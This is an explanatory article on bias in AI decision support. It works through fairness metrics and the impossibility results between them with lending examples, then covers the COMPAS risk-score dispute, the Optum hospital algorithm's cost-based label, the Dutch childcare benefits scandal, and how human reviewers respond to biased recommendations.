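# Bias in AI decision support: its risks, ways to reduce it, and what developers and users are asked to commit to

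## What biased decision support is and how disparities are measured

AI decision support is software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation for a person or organisation to use in making a decision about someone. Banks use it to assess loan applications, employers to screen CVs, hospitals to identify patients who might need extra care, and American courts to assess defendants awaiting trial. Some systems are formulas with a few dozen inputs. Others are large language models, the kind behind chatbots, which can read a whole case file and write a recommendation. Most of the controversy is about consequential decisions, meaning those that affect someone's liberty or their access to work, credit, housing, health care, education or benefits.

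The controversy is over bias, meaning that outputs can differ without good reason by race, sex, age, nationality or another sensitive attribute (a characteristic on which law restricts discrimination). *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry (Birhane, 2026), defines the term as prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate "or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes. This definition covers both a measured difference between groups and a moral judgment of that difference, and people in this field often shift from one to the other. A disparity, in the narrow sense, is only the measured difference, whether or not it is justified.

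### How a score becomes a decision

A lender, for example, has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories, and of whether they repaid. A program searches these records for the pattern that best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted, then uses it to give each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the probability of repayment.

A score such as 0.62 leads to a lending decision only once the lender chooses a threshold and approves the applicants above it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes lending this way, using FICO scores, the standard American credit scores. If the lender raises the threshold, it turns away more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid.

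The right threshold for approving a loan depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses from a default. Suppose a repaid loan earns £100 and a default loses £400. At a repayment probability s, the expected gain is 100s − 400(1 − s), which is positive only when s is above 0.8. If a default lost only £100, the right threshold would be 0.5, and the same model would also approve applicants scoring between 0.5 and 0.8. A complaint about the decisions may therefore be about the threshold rather than the model.

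Decisions often don't follow a fixed threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, note that in courts and clinics a human expert receives the risk estimate, weighs it with all the other information available, and makes the decision.

### The case for action, as four claims

Many researchers, civil-rights groups and regulators want two things at once: fairness work while developers train and test models, and commitments from the organisations that build and use them. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, has the whole argument in compressed form for language models. It comes apart into four claims:

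1. Model outputs are biased in consequential settings such as hiring, lending and medical triage.
2. People act on those outputs, so biased recommendations turn into biased decisions.
3. Mitigation, meaning any change to data, training, outputs or prompts that is meant to reduce a disparity, can reduce the bias, and evaluation can confirm that it has.
4. Technical work alone is not enough. Providers (who develop the systems) and deployers (who use them on people) also need obligations, such as audits, records and a route of appeal.

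These are separate empirical claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. A biased model does little damage if everyone ignores its advice. A mitigation could reduce a disparity but make the model worse at its job, or only move the disparity somewhere nobody is checking. If developers reliably fixed such problems for commercial reasons, the case for obligations would be much weaker. Each claim also needs different evidence: comparisons of outputs across groups (including paired audits, which submit cases identical except for a signal such as the name), experiments on people who receive advice, before-and-after tests of a mitigation, and records of what organisations do when nobody obliges them.

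*AI Insights* also warns that measures of bias often conflict, and asks organisations to record which compromises they accepted. The conflict arises from arithmetic, as a small example shows.

### The measures, on 2,000 loan applicants

A lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. In A, 500 of the applicants would repay; in B, 300 would. Using its model's scores, the lender approves 500 people in A, of whom 400 repay, and 300 in B, of whom 240 repay. (A real lender never finds out what the people it refused would have done. Here we get to know.)

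| | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | approved, would repay | 400 | 240 |
| False positives (FP) | approved, would default | 100 | 60 |
| False negatives (FN) | refused, would repay | 100 | 60 |
| True negatives (TN) | refused, would default | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 50% | 30% |
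| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 8.6% |
| Precision (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

The selection rate gap is the difference between groups in the share who get the favourable decision:

selection rate gap = selection rate in A − selection rate in B = 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points.

A gap of zero is statistical parity, also called demographic parity. It has the practical advantage that it can be measured without knowing who would have repaid, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks adopt it. The same paper recommends checking the base rates before enforcing parity. In the example, a lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 500 and the 300 who repay, and would still show a gap of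 20 points. Hardt and colleagues object to parity for that reason, and also because a lender could reach it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

Their own proposal looks only at people who deserve the loan. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates:

equal opportunity gap = TPR in A − TPR in B = 80% − 80% = 0.

Someone who would repay has the same chance of approval in either group. Equalized odds is stricter. It also asks for the same treatment of people who would default:

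TPR in A = TPR in B, and FPR in A = FPR in B.

The lender fails this, with false positive rates of 20% and 8.6%.

Precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, is 80% for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal precision across groups predictive parity.

Calibration applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. For every score s, and in each group separately,

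P(would repay, given score s and group) = s.

If the score is well calibrated, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay in both group A and group B. Chouldechova's version is slightly looser and requires only that the two percentages be equal. A well-calibrated score can still give unequal precision, because one group's approved applicants may score far above the threshold while the other's score just above it.

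### Why the gap has to be there

The lender does well on precision and equal opportunity but badly on false positives and selection rates. The figures in the table depend on one another in ways that a few lines of algebra can show, so a better model may not be enough to remove the disparities.

In a group of N people, the true positives number TPR × p × N and the false positives number FPR × (1 − p) × N. Precision fixes the ratio between them: for each approved person who repays there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved people who default. Therefore

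FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

which rearranges to the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. For group B it gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%. Precision and the true positive rate are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), the odds that an applicant would repay. While the base rates are 50% and 30%, no imperfect model can equalise precision, the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so the lender has to choose which one will differ between the groups.

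The lender's options are unattractive. To lower A's false positive rate to 8.6% while keeping precision at 80%, it would have to let A's true positive rate fall to 34%, approving 171 of A's 500 good payers instead of 400. If it instead kept both true positive rates at 80% and raised B's false positive rate to 20%, it would lend to 80 more people in B who will default but no more who will repay, and precision in B would drop to 63%. Statistical parity at 50% would mean approving 500 people in B, of whom at most 300 can repay, whatever model the lender uses.

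Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores. They ask for calibration within each group, and also for balance: the people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who would default. Call these averages m₁ and m₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

With balance, m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, so the equation must hold for the same two values at p = 0.5 and p = 0.3. Its right-hand side is a straight line in p, and a line that equals p at two points equals it everywhere. Setting p = 0 and p = 1 then gives m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1. Everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly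 meet all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies equally to scores produced by people, such as a committee of loan officers.

The true positive rates in the worked example happen to match. With one calibrated score and one threshold for everybody, they usually differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) tests that case with the same base rates, 50% and 30%, and finds a gap at every threshold. In lending terms, the lender always approves a larger share of A's defaulters than of B's. It also refuses a smaller share of A's good payers, which means A has a lower false negative rate.

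Researchers on educational and employment tests were already finding in the 1960s and 1970s that their definitions of fairness conflicted, as Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Smola and Smola sort the usual criteria into three families (equal selection, equal error rates, and equal meaning of a score) and show that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of them. They also show that if the two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on a finite checklist still fails some other test, even when the base rates are the same. Passing a checklist therefore cannot certify that a model is fair. However, the failed test may be one that nobody has any reason to care about, and in their analysis a longer, well-chosen checklist leaves less room for hidden differences.

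The discussion so far assumes that base rates are fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them vary, because people change their behaviour when they know how an institution will classify them. In their design, the institution first equalises the error rates, partly by randomising decisions, and then adjusts the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict. However, the same decision may then carry different consequences for members of different groups, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

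### COMPAS, where both sides had the numbers right

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It rates a defendant's likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, which its developer, Northpointe, denied.

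ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts for scores from Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The reporters searched court records for new arrests within two years and counted every score above "low" as higher risk. Here a positive is unfavorable to the person, and a false positive is someone labeled higher risk who had no new arrest in that period.

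| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision of the higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been given the higher-risk label. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, which shows that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both calculations were correct. In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the people with the label in each group went on to commit new crimes, but argued that the errors among the other 40% fell very unevenly.

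Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% and 39%, a score with equal precision for both groups must have unequal error rates. If both groups had the overall precision (61%) and the overall true positive rate (63%) and differed only in their base rates, the identity linking these quantities would give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. By this estimate, the base rates alone account for about 16 points of the 21-point gap. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white ones.

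A difference in false positive rates can still harm defendants. Chouldechova considers what would happen if courts gave a long penalty to everyone with a high-risk label and a short one to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups would equal the difference between the long and short penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added a year, Black defendants who never reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who never reoffended. Criminal history did not fully explain the difference in false positive rates. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and severity of charge, the odds of a false high-risk label were still 1.72 times higher for Black defendants. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant failing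 to label about 70% of Black reoffenders high-risk. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal precision.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified a flaw in the data that both sides had missed. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the base rates to 43% and 30%, and precision to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates don't change, because they count only people without a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and Northpointe's claim of equal precision looks slightly weaker.

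A deeper problem is that the base rates record arrests, while courts want to predict crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, every row in the table is wrong by an amount that no one can work out from the table.

### A disparity and a wrong

Every score fails some measure of fairness, but Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that this does not make every score unfair. In the paper's example, each person gets a coin labelled with its chance of heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. The prediction rule is that a person will toss heads if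 their coin's label is above 0.5.

No one could predict the tosses better than this, and it is hard to see whom the method treats unfairly. If the coins land in line with their labels, each room has 10 people who toss heads, so the base rates are equal. The predictions are still less accurate in room B, because its coins are harder to predict. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, and precision is 75% in A and 60% in B. Hedden examines eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups as requirements of fairness.

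Error rates depend on how far people are from the decision threshold, and that distance differs between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) illustrates it with a bank that applies a 50% threshold to all applicants. Approved borrowers repay at a rate of 71% in one group and 64% in the other. An investigator who saw only these rates would wrongly conclude that the bank had held the first group to a stricter standard.

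It is unclear how far this carries over to race or sex. Hedden concedes that rooms are not like races, because nobody's room has shaped their life or their coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reviews the work of several philosophers who think this difference is crucial. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening everyone else. Grant is concerned with people in poor neighbourhoods who would repay but lack the usual evidence to prove it. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen also questions the exception for calibration. He observes that in ordinary hiring nobody takes a lack of calibration to entail unfair bias, and doubts that algorithms should be different.

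Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a position between these camps that seems about right. She argues that an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness and investigate, but is not itself unfair. Hedden also allows that a failed criterion may be some evidence that a model is relying on group membership or on a proxy, a variable that stands in for it.

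Which disparity an investigator should measure depends on what happens to people after they are scored. A false high-risk label does grave harm if it sends someone to jail, but it might help them if it leads to housing support or drug treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* matches measures to uses: equal false positive rates for detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to further checks, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold.

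The false positive gap in the lending example probably does not wrong group B, because it means that people in B who would default are less likely than their counterparts in A to be given loans they cannot repay. The 20-point gap in selection rates is harder to judge. Perhaps B's applicants have lower incomes because of discrimination a generation ago, in which case the model may be accurate and the injustice lies outside it. Or the lender's records may show defaults in B that never happened, in which case the 30% is itself an error. The table would be identical in both cases, but the remedies would be almost entirely different.

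## How bias gets into a model, and the harm it has done in use

Bias enters a model mostly through its training data, because the model learns to reproduce whatever patterns the data contain. If a lender's records show that 30% of group B repay their loans, neither the lender nor a model trained on those records can tell from them alone whether the figure is true. Bias can enter through the data in several ways, and a check that detects one can miss another.

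### A label that measures the wrong thing

A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called a label. Organisations often have no record of what they want to predict, such as illness or crime, so they use a substitute they do record, such as medical bills or arrests. If the substitute differs from the real outcome more for one group than for another, the model's predictions of that outcome will be further off for that group.

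The best-documented example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the software's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later medical records. Outsiders rarely get such access to a commercial product. The software calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

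At the 97th percentile of the software's risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These differences arose because the software predicted next year's medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include practical barriers such as transport and childcare, distrust, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

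The score predicted spending very well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median), so it passed the calibration test, the only criterion that Hedden's analysis did not reject. But calibration compares a score only with its label, so if the label is wrong, a well-calibrated score is wrong in the same way.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways, with very different results. In a simulation, they replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. The share of Black patients among those the software selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely cited figure relies on patients' actual later health, which cannot be known in advance. For the second estimate, they trained three new models on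 the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. The table shows which patients each model placed in the riskiest 3%.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients in the riskiest 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
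| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which is what the programme was meant to do.

Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, made the algorithm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019). When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company with their results, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed them. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They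 planned to keep working together, unpaid, and hoped to put the improvements into a future version.

In public the company was more defensive. It thanked the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost", and stressed that the score was only one of many things doctors should consider. New York's health and financial regulators told it to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. One industry analyst objected that the study covered a single medical centre, and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The company's own nationwide analysis mostly answers her first point. As for the second, doctors at the hospital did have a say in who enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling people at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, would have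 given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

To detect a wrong label, an auditor needs a second, more direct measure of what the organisation cares about, and must check whether groups with the same score differ on it. This may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisits the health-cost problem and identifies the label that minimised the bias, using data from 1,024 patients, half of them Black, and a measure of how easily a model learns each group's data. But the method can only identify the best of the available labels. Hospitals can check spending against diagnoses and blood tests, while courts have no equivalent record of undetected crime to check arrests against.

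### Outcomes seen only for people who were selected earlier

Lenders see repayment only from people they approved, and courts learn whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge released them. Researchers call outcomes recorded in this way selective labels. The training data cover only the people whom earlier decision-makers approved or released, but the model scores every applicant or defendant.

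Suppose 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, have a short credit history, and 60 in each would repay. Loan officers approve 80 of the applicants in A, more or less at random, and 48 repay. They approve only 20 in B, all people they know personally, and 18 repay. The recorded repayment rate is 60% in A and 90% in B, so a model trained on these records will overrate applicants with short histories in B, the group the officers discriminated against. If the officers had approved nobody in B, the model would have had to extrapolate from other customers, and could have overrated or underrated these applicants.

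A lender cannot learn any of this from the approved cases alone. It could approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and see who repays, but that costs money, and doing the same in bail or medicine may be unacceptable. A cheaper check is to compare strict and lenient loan officers. If applications are assigned to officers at random, a lenient officer will have approved some people like those a strict officer refused, and whether those people repaid fills part of the gap in the strict officer's records.

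### Small or poor samples

Training adjusts a model to be accurate on average. If a group supplies 5% of a lending model's training examples, and its members repay for somewhat different reasons than other borrowers, the model can fail to capture those reasons and still be almost as accurate overall. Its scores for that group will then be less reliable. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of face-detection software that works less well on Black faces, probably because its developers trained it largely on white ones.

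A group can also be large but poorly recorded. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes but are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care, so a model that relies on them can perform differently for people who rarely see a doctor. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) cites earlier studies in which models predicting intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks worked less well for poorer populations.

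Developers can check for bias by measuring accuracy separately for each group, but the shortage of data that weakened the model also makes this check less reliable. Suppose the test data include 400 good payers from A and 10 from B, and the model approves 80% of each. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for A and 25 for B. The true rate for B could be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%, so the check could easily miss a large gap between the groups.

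### Proxies, and why deleting the attribute is not enough

Removing race or sex from the data, many people's first suggestion, does not always remove bias. Optum's software excluded race and still underrated Black patients' needs. Other variables carry much of the same information. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a person's address often predicts their race fairly accurately. A person's choice of words may also reveal their gender or upbringing.

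A small calculation shows how much a single proxy can restore. A lender's records show 50% of group A repaying and 30% of group B, and the groups are the same size. In B, 80% of people live in the north of the city and 20% in the south. In A it is the other way round. The lender deletes group membership and lets the model see only the district:

score in the north = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

score in the south = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46%

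average score in A − average score in B = (0.8 − 0.2) × (46% − 34%) = 7.2 percentage points.

One variable has restored more than a third of the original 20-point gap, and each further variable linked to group membership can restore more. With a threshold of 40%, the lender approves everyone in the south and no one in the north, so it approves 80% of A and 20% of B. If the 30% was an error in the records, the error now also harms the members of A who live in the north.

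The lender could delete the district as well, but other data can also carry bias. Kusner and Loftus point out that even a count of previous offences can reflect biased policing, so the developer must either remove nearly everything or keep some biased data. Deleting race from the data also makes auditing harder, because an organisation that does not know its applicants' race cannot compare outcomes between races.

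An auditor can look for proxies by trying to predict the sensitive attribute from the model's other inputs. If this works, proxies are available, but the model may not rely on them. A paired audit tests the model's behaviour directly, but it can understate discrimination because few signs of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. Kusner and Loftus prefer to model causes explicitly and ask what the output would have been if the person had belonged to another group. In their example, a visa model that used only the applicant's type of work, not religion or country of origin, would pass this test for religion. However, different causal models can fit the same data equally well, so the answer depends partly on assumptions.

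Proxies can also be blamed for more bias than they cause. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, the switch also increased differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them. Most of the effect came from machine learning's greater flexibility, which let it find finer patterns linking permitted variables to default, rather than from reconstructing race from other variables.

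A more flexible model can widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups without using any proxy for race. Imagine that an older model gives 1,000 borrowers the same 10% risk of default, and a newer one correctly separates them into 500 with a risk of 5% and 500 with a risk of 15%. The average risk is still 10%, so lower interest rates for some borrowers come with higher rates for others. If one racial group has more members in the riskier half than in the safer half, it will pay more on average, even though the predictions have improved. The evidence for this effect comes from past loans and a simulated market, not from observing what lenders did after adopting machine learning. Still, it suggests that better prediction can widen gaps between groups and can't be relied on to close them by itself.

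### Feedback

Decisions made with a model also produce the data used to train the next one. Suppose a benefits office checks 1,000 claims a year, and 10% of claims are wrong in both group A and group B. The office arbitrarily starts by checking 600 claims from B and 400 from A, and finds 60 errors in B and 40 in A. If it divides the next year's checks in proportion to the errors found, it will again check 600 and 400, and again find 60 and 40. The disparity never corrects itself, and every year's figures seem to justify it. If the office instead checks only claims from the group with more recorded errors, it will collect no more data on A after the first year.

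In this example the error rate is 10% in both groups, so the mistake is to count errors without dividing by the number of checks. Real offices do not check claims at random within each group, so even the rates can mislead, for the same reasons that repayment rates misled the person investigating the bank. A more dependable test is to check some claims at random every year, regardless of score, and keep those results separate. An auditor also needs a record of each round of training, which the Dutch tax office did not keep for the first few years of its best-known model.

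### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands about 583,000 households receive childcare benefit, which covers up to 96% of the costs for families with low incomes. The state pays in advance and checks entitlement later, so a family that loses its entitlement may suddenly have to repay a large sum. From 2011 the government became increasingly strict about fraud, particularly after a criminal gang used Bulgarian citizens to claim benefits on a large scale. In 2013 the benefits department of the tax office introduced a model to choose which applications its staff should examine.

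*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, reconstructs how the model for childcare benefit applications worked. Its developers trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and produced a score between 0 and 1. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough on its own to make it high. The model did not distinguish between non-Dutch nationalities, and it treated people with dual nationality as Dutch.

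Nationality was a poor proxy for entitlement. A foreign parent's entitlement depends partly on living in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for that. The regulator found the use of nationality unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. The department had already removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. The department said this was because public information and a better application form had reduced mistakes.

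In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International describes a "discriminatory loop". A model that learns from past cases is certainly open to such a loop, but it is hard to establish how strong any loop was here because the department did not document training before March 2016. The nationality indicator disappeared, which suggests that the loop, if there was one, did not simply keep growing.

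Staff examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being able to see which indicators had produced the score. They could hold back payments and ask for documents. What turned these checks into a disaster was mostly the work of officials and institutions, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) makes clear:

- For a missing signature or a late contribution to nursery fees, the tax office could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros.
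- It consistently refused to tell parents what was wrong with their applications, so they had no way to put it right.
- It had to pay for its new methods of fraud detection with the money it recovered, which gave it a reason to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were accurate.

Officials also used nationality independently of the model. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a July 2013 request for monthly data on the nationality of all applicants, which staff wanted to use to spot unusual activity by particular groups. In two fraud investigations, officials pulled the records of every applicant of a particular nationality. Nobody can now establish how often they ran the monthly search, because the employee responsible deleted the queries, citing privacy rules. In July 2017 the tax office assured the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for checks.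 The head of the benefits department admitted only in April 2019 that this assurance had been wrong or incomplete.

For years the courts did not stop this. The Raad van State, the highest Dutch administrative court, upheld judgments against parents. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the chairman of the data protection regulator later called those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness". The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that November the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

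Dutch News puts the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud in the tens of thousands, though a precise count may never exist. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny this but said it could draw no firm conclusion without reassessing every file. Many real victims are still waiting. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling claims for additional compensation was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027. On 25 November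 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament have taken up the ruling with the government (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

The model probably selected only a minority of the victims. A member of staff told the regulator that the 100 highest-scoring applications were passed on each month. At that rate, the model would have selected at most 7,000 between 2013 and October 2018, far fewer than the number of parents accused. The true figure may be higher, because the department also said that it checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8. Amnesty itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

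The nationality indicator alone could not explain the disparity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax office was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for scrutiny, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, and the indicator counted them as Dutch, so their higher selection rates must have come from the model's other indicators or from the officials' own choices.

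### Dutch selection algorithms since the scandal

Dutch agencies continued to use algorithms to select people for checks. In November 2024 the regulator found that the student grants agency had discriminated by using an algorithm to look for abuse of the grant for students living away from home. Its criteria included the student's type of education, according to DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory*.

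The tax office came under scrutiny again in 2025. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom wrote in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had found half of the office's selection algorithms to be unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The journalists who broke the story counted more than 50 illegal algorithms. The tax office called that conclusion exaggerated, because the regulator had only expressed serious doubts about whether the algorithms were lawful. Doubts about an algorithm's justification are not a measured disparity, but these were serious enough for the regulator to demand a plan for testing the tools. It reviewed that plan in February 2026 in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism went further and urged the government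 to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, as NL Times reported in *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### How common is this, and would people do better?

These cases show that biased systems have reached millions of people, but we can't use them to estimate what share of deployed systems are biased, because researchers and regulators tend to investigate where someone already suspects a problem or in the unusual cases where data are available. Even in medicine, where records are good, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models. The closest figure here to a rate is the Dutch regulator's "half", which covers one tax office and concerns legal justification.

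Other products may share the mistake in Optum's software. Obermeyer and colleagues report that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates, and that predicting cost was the standard approach. When the Society of Actuaries assessed the ten most widely used products, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. If the other products also use spending as a measure of need, they probably underestimate Black patients' needs too, though the size of the error would vary by product and population.

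These cases provide little evidence on whether people would decide more fairly without the software. Dutch officials searched by nationality on their own initiative, so switching off the model would not have ended the discrimination. The hospital doctors whose choices Obermeyer and colleagues analysed could see the software's scores. Doctors choosing patients without the scores might have noticed more of the sick Black patients the software missed, or fewer, but the study had no such comparison group.

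## What people do with a biased recommendation

Organisations that use decision support often answer complaints about bias by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, as Optum did when it defended its hospital software. Human review is common, and some laws now require it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review.

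A reviewer may correct the bias in a recommendation or pass it on, so review does not always protect people. A reviewer may also apply the advice differently to different groups, for example by trusting a high risk score more readily when the defendant is Black. Even a fair score can then lead to unfair decisions. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to know what similar reviewers would have decided without the advice. Nobody knows this for the hospital doctors who used Optum's software.

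*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two opposing tendencies found in older research on automation. In automation bias, people overlook problems that a machine has not flagged or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. In algorithm aversion, people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than another person's.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

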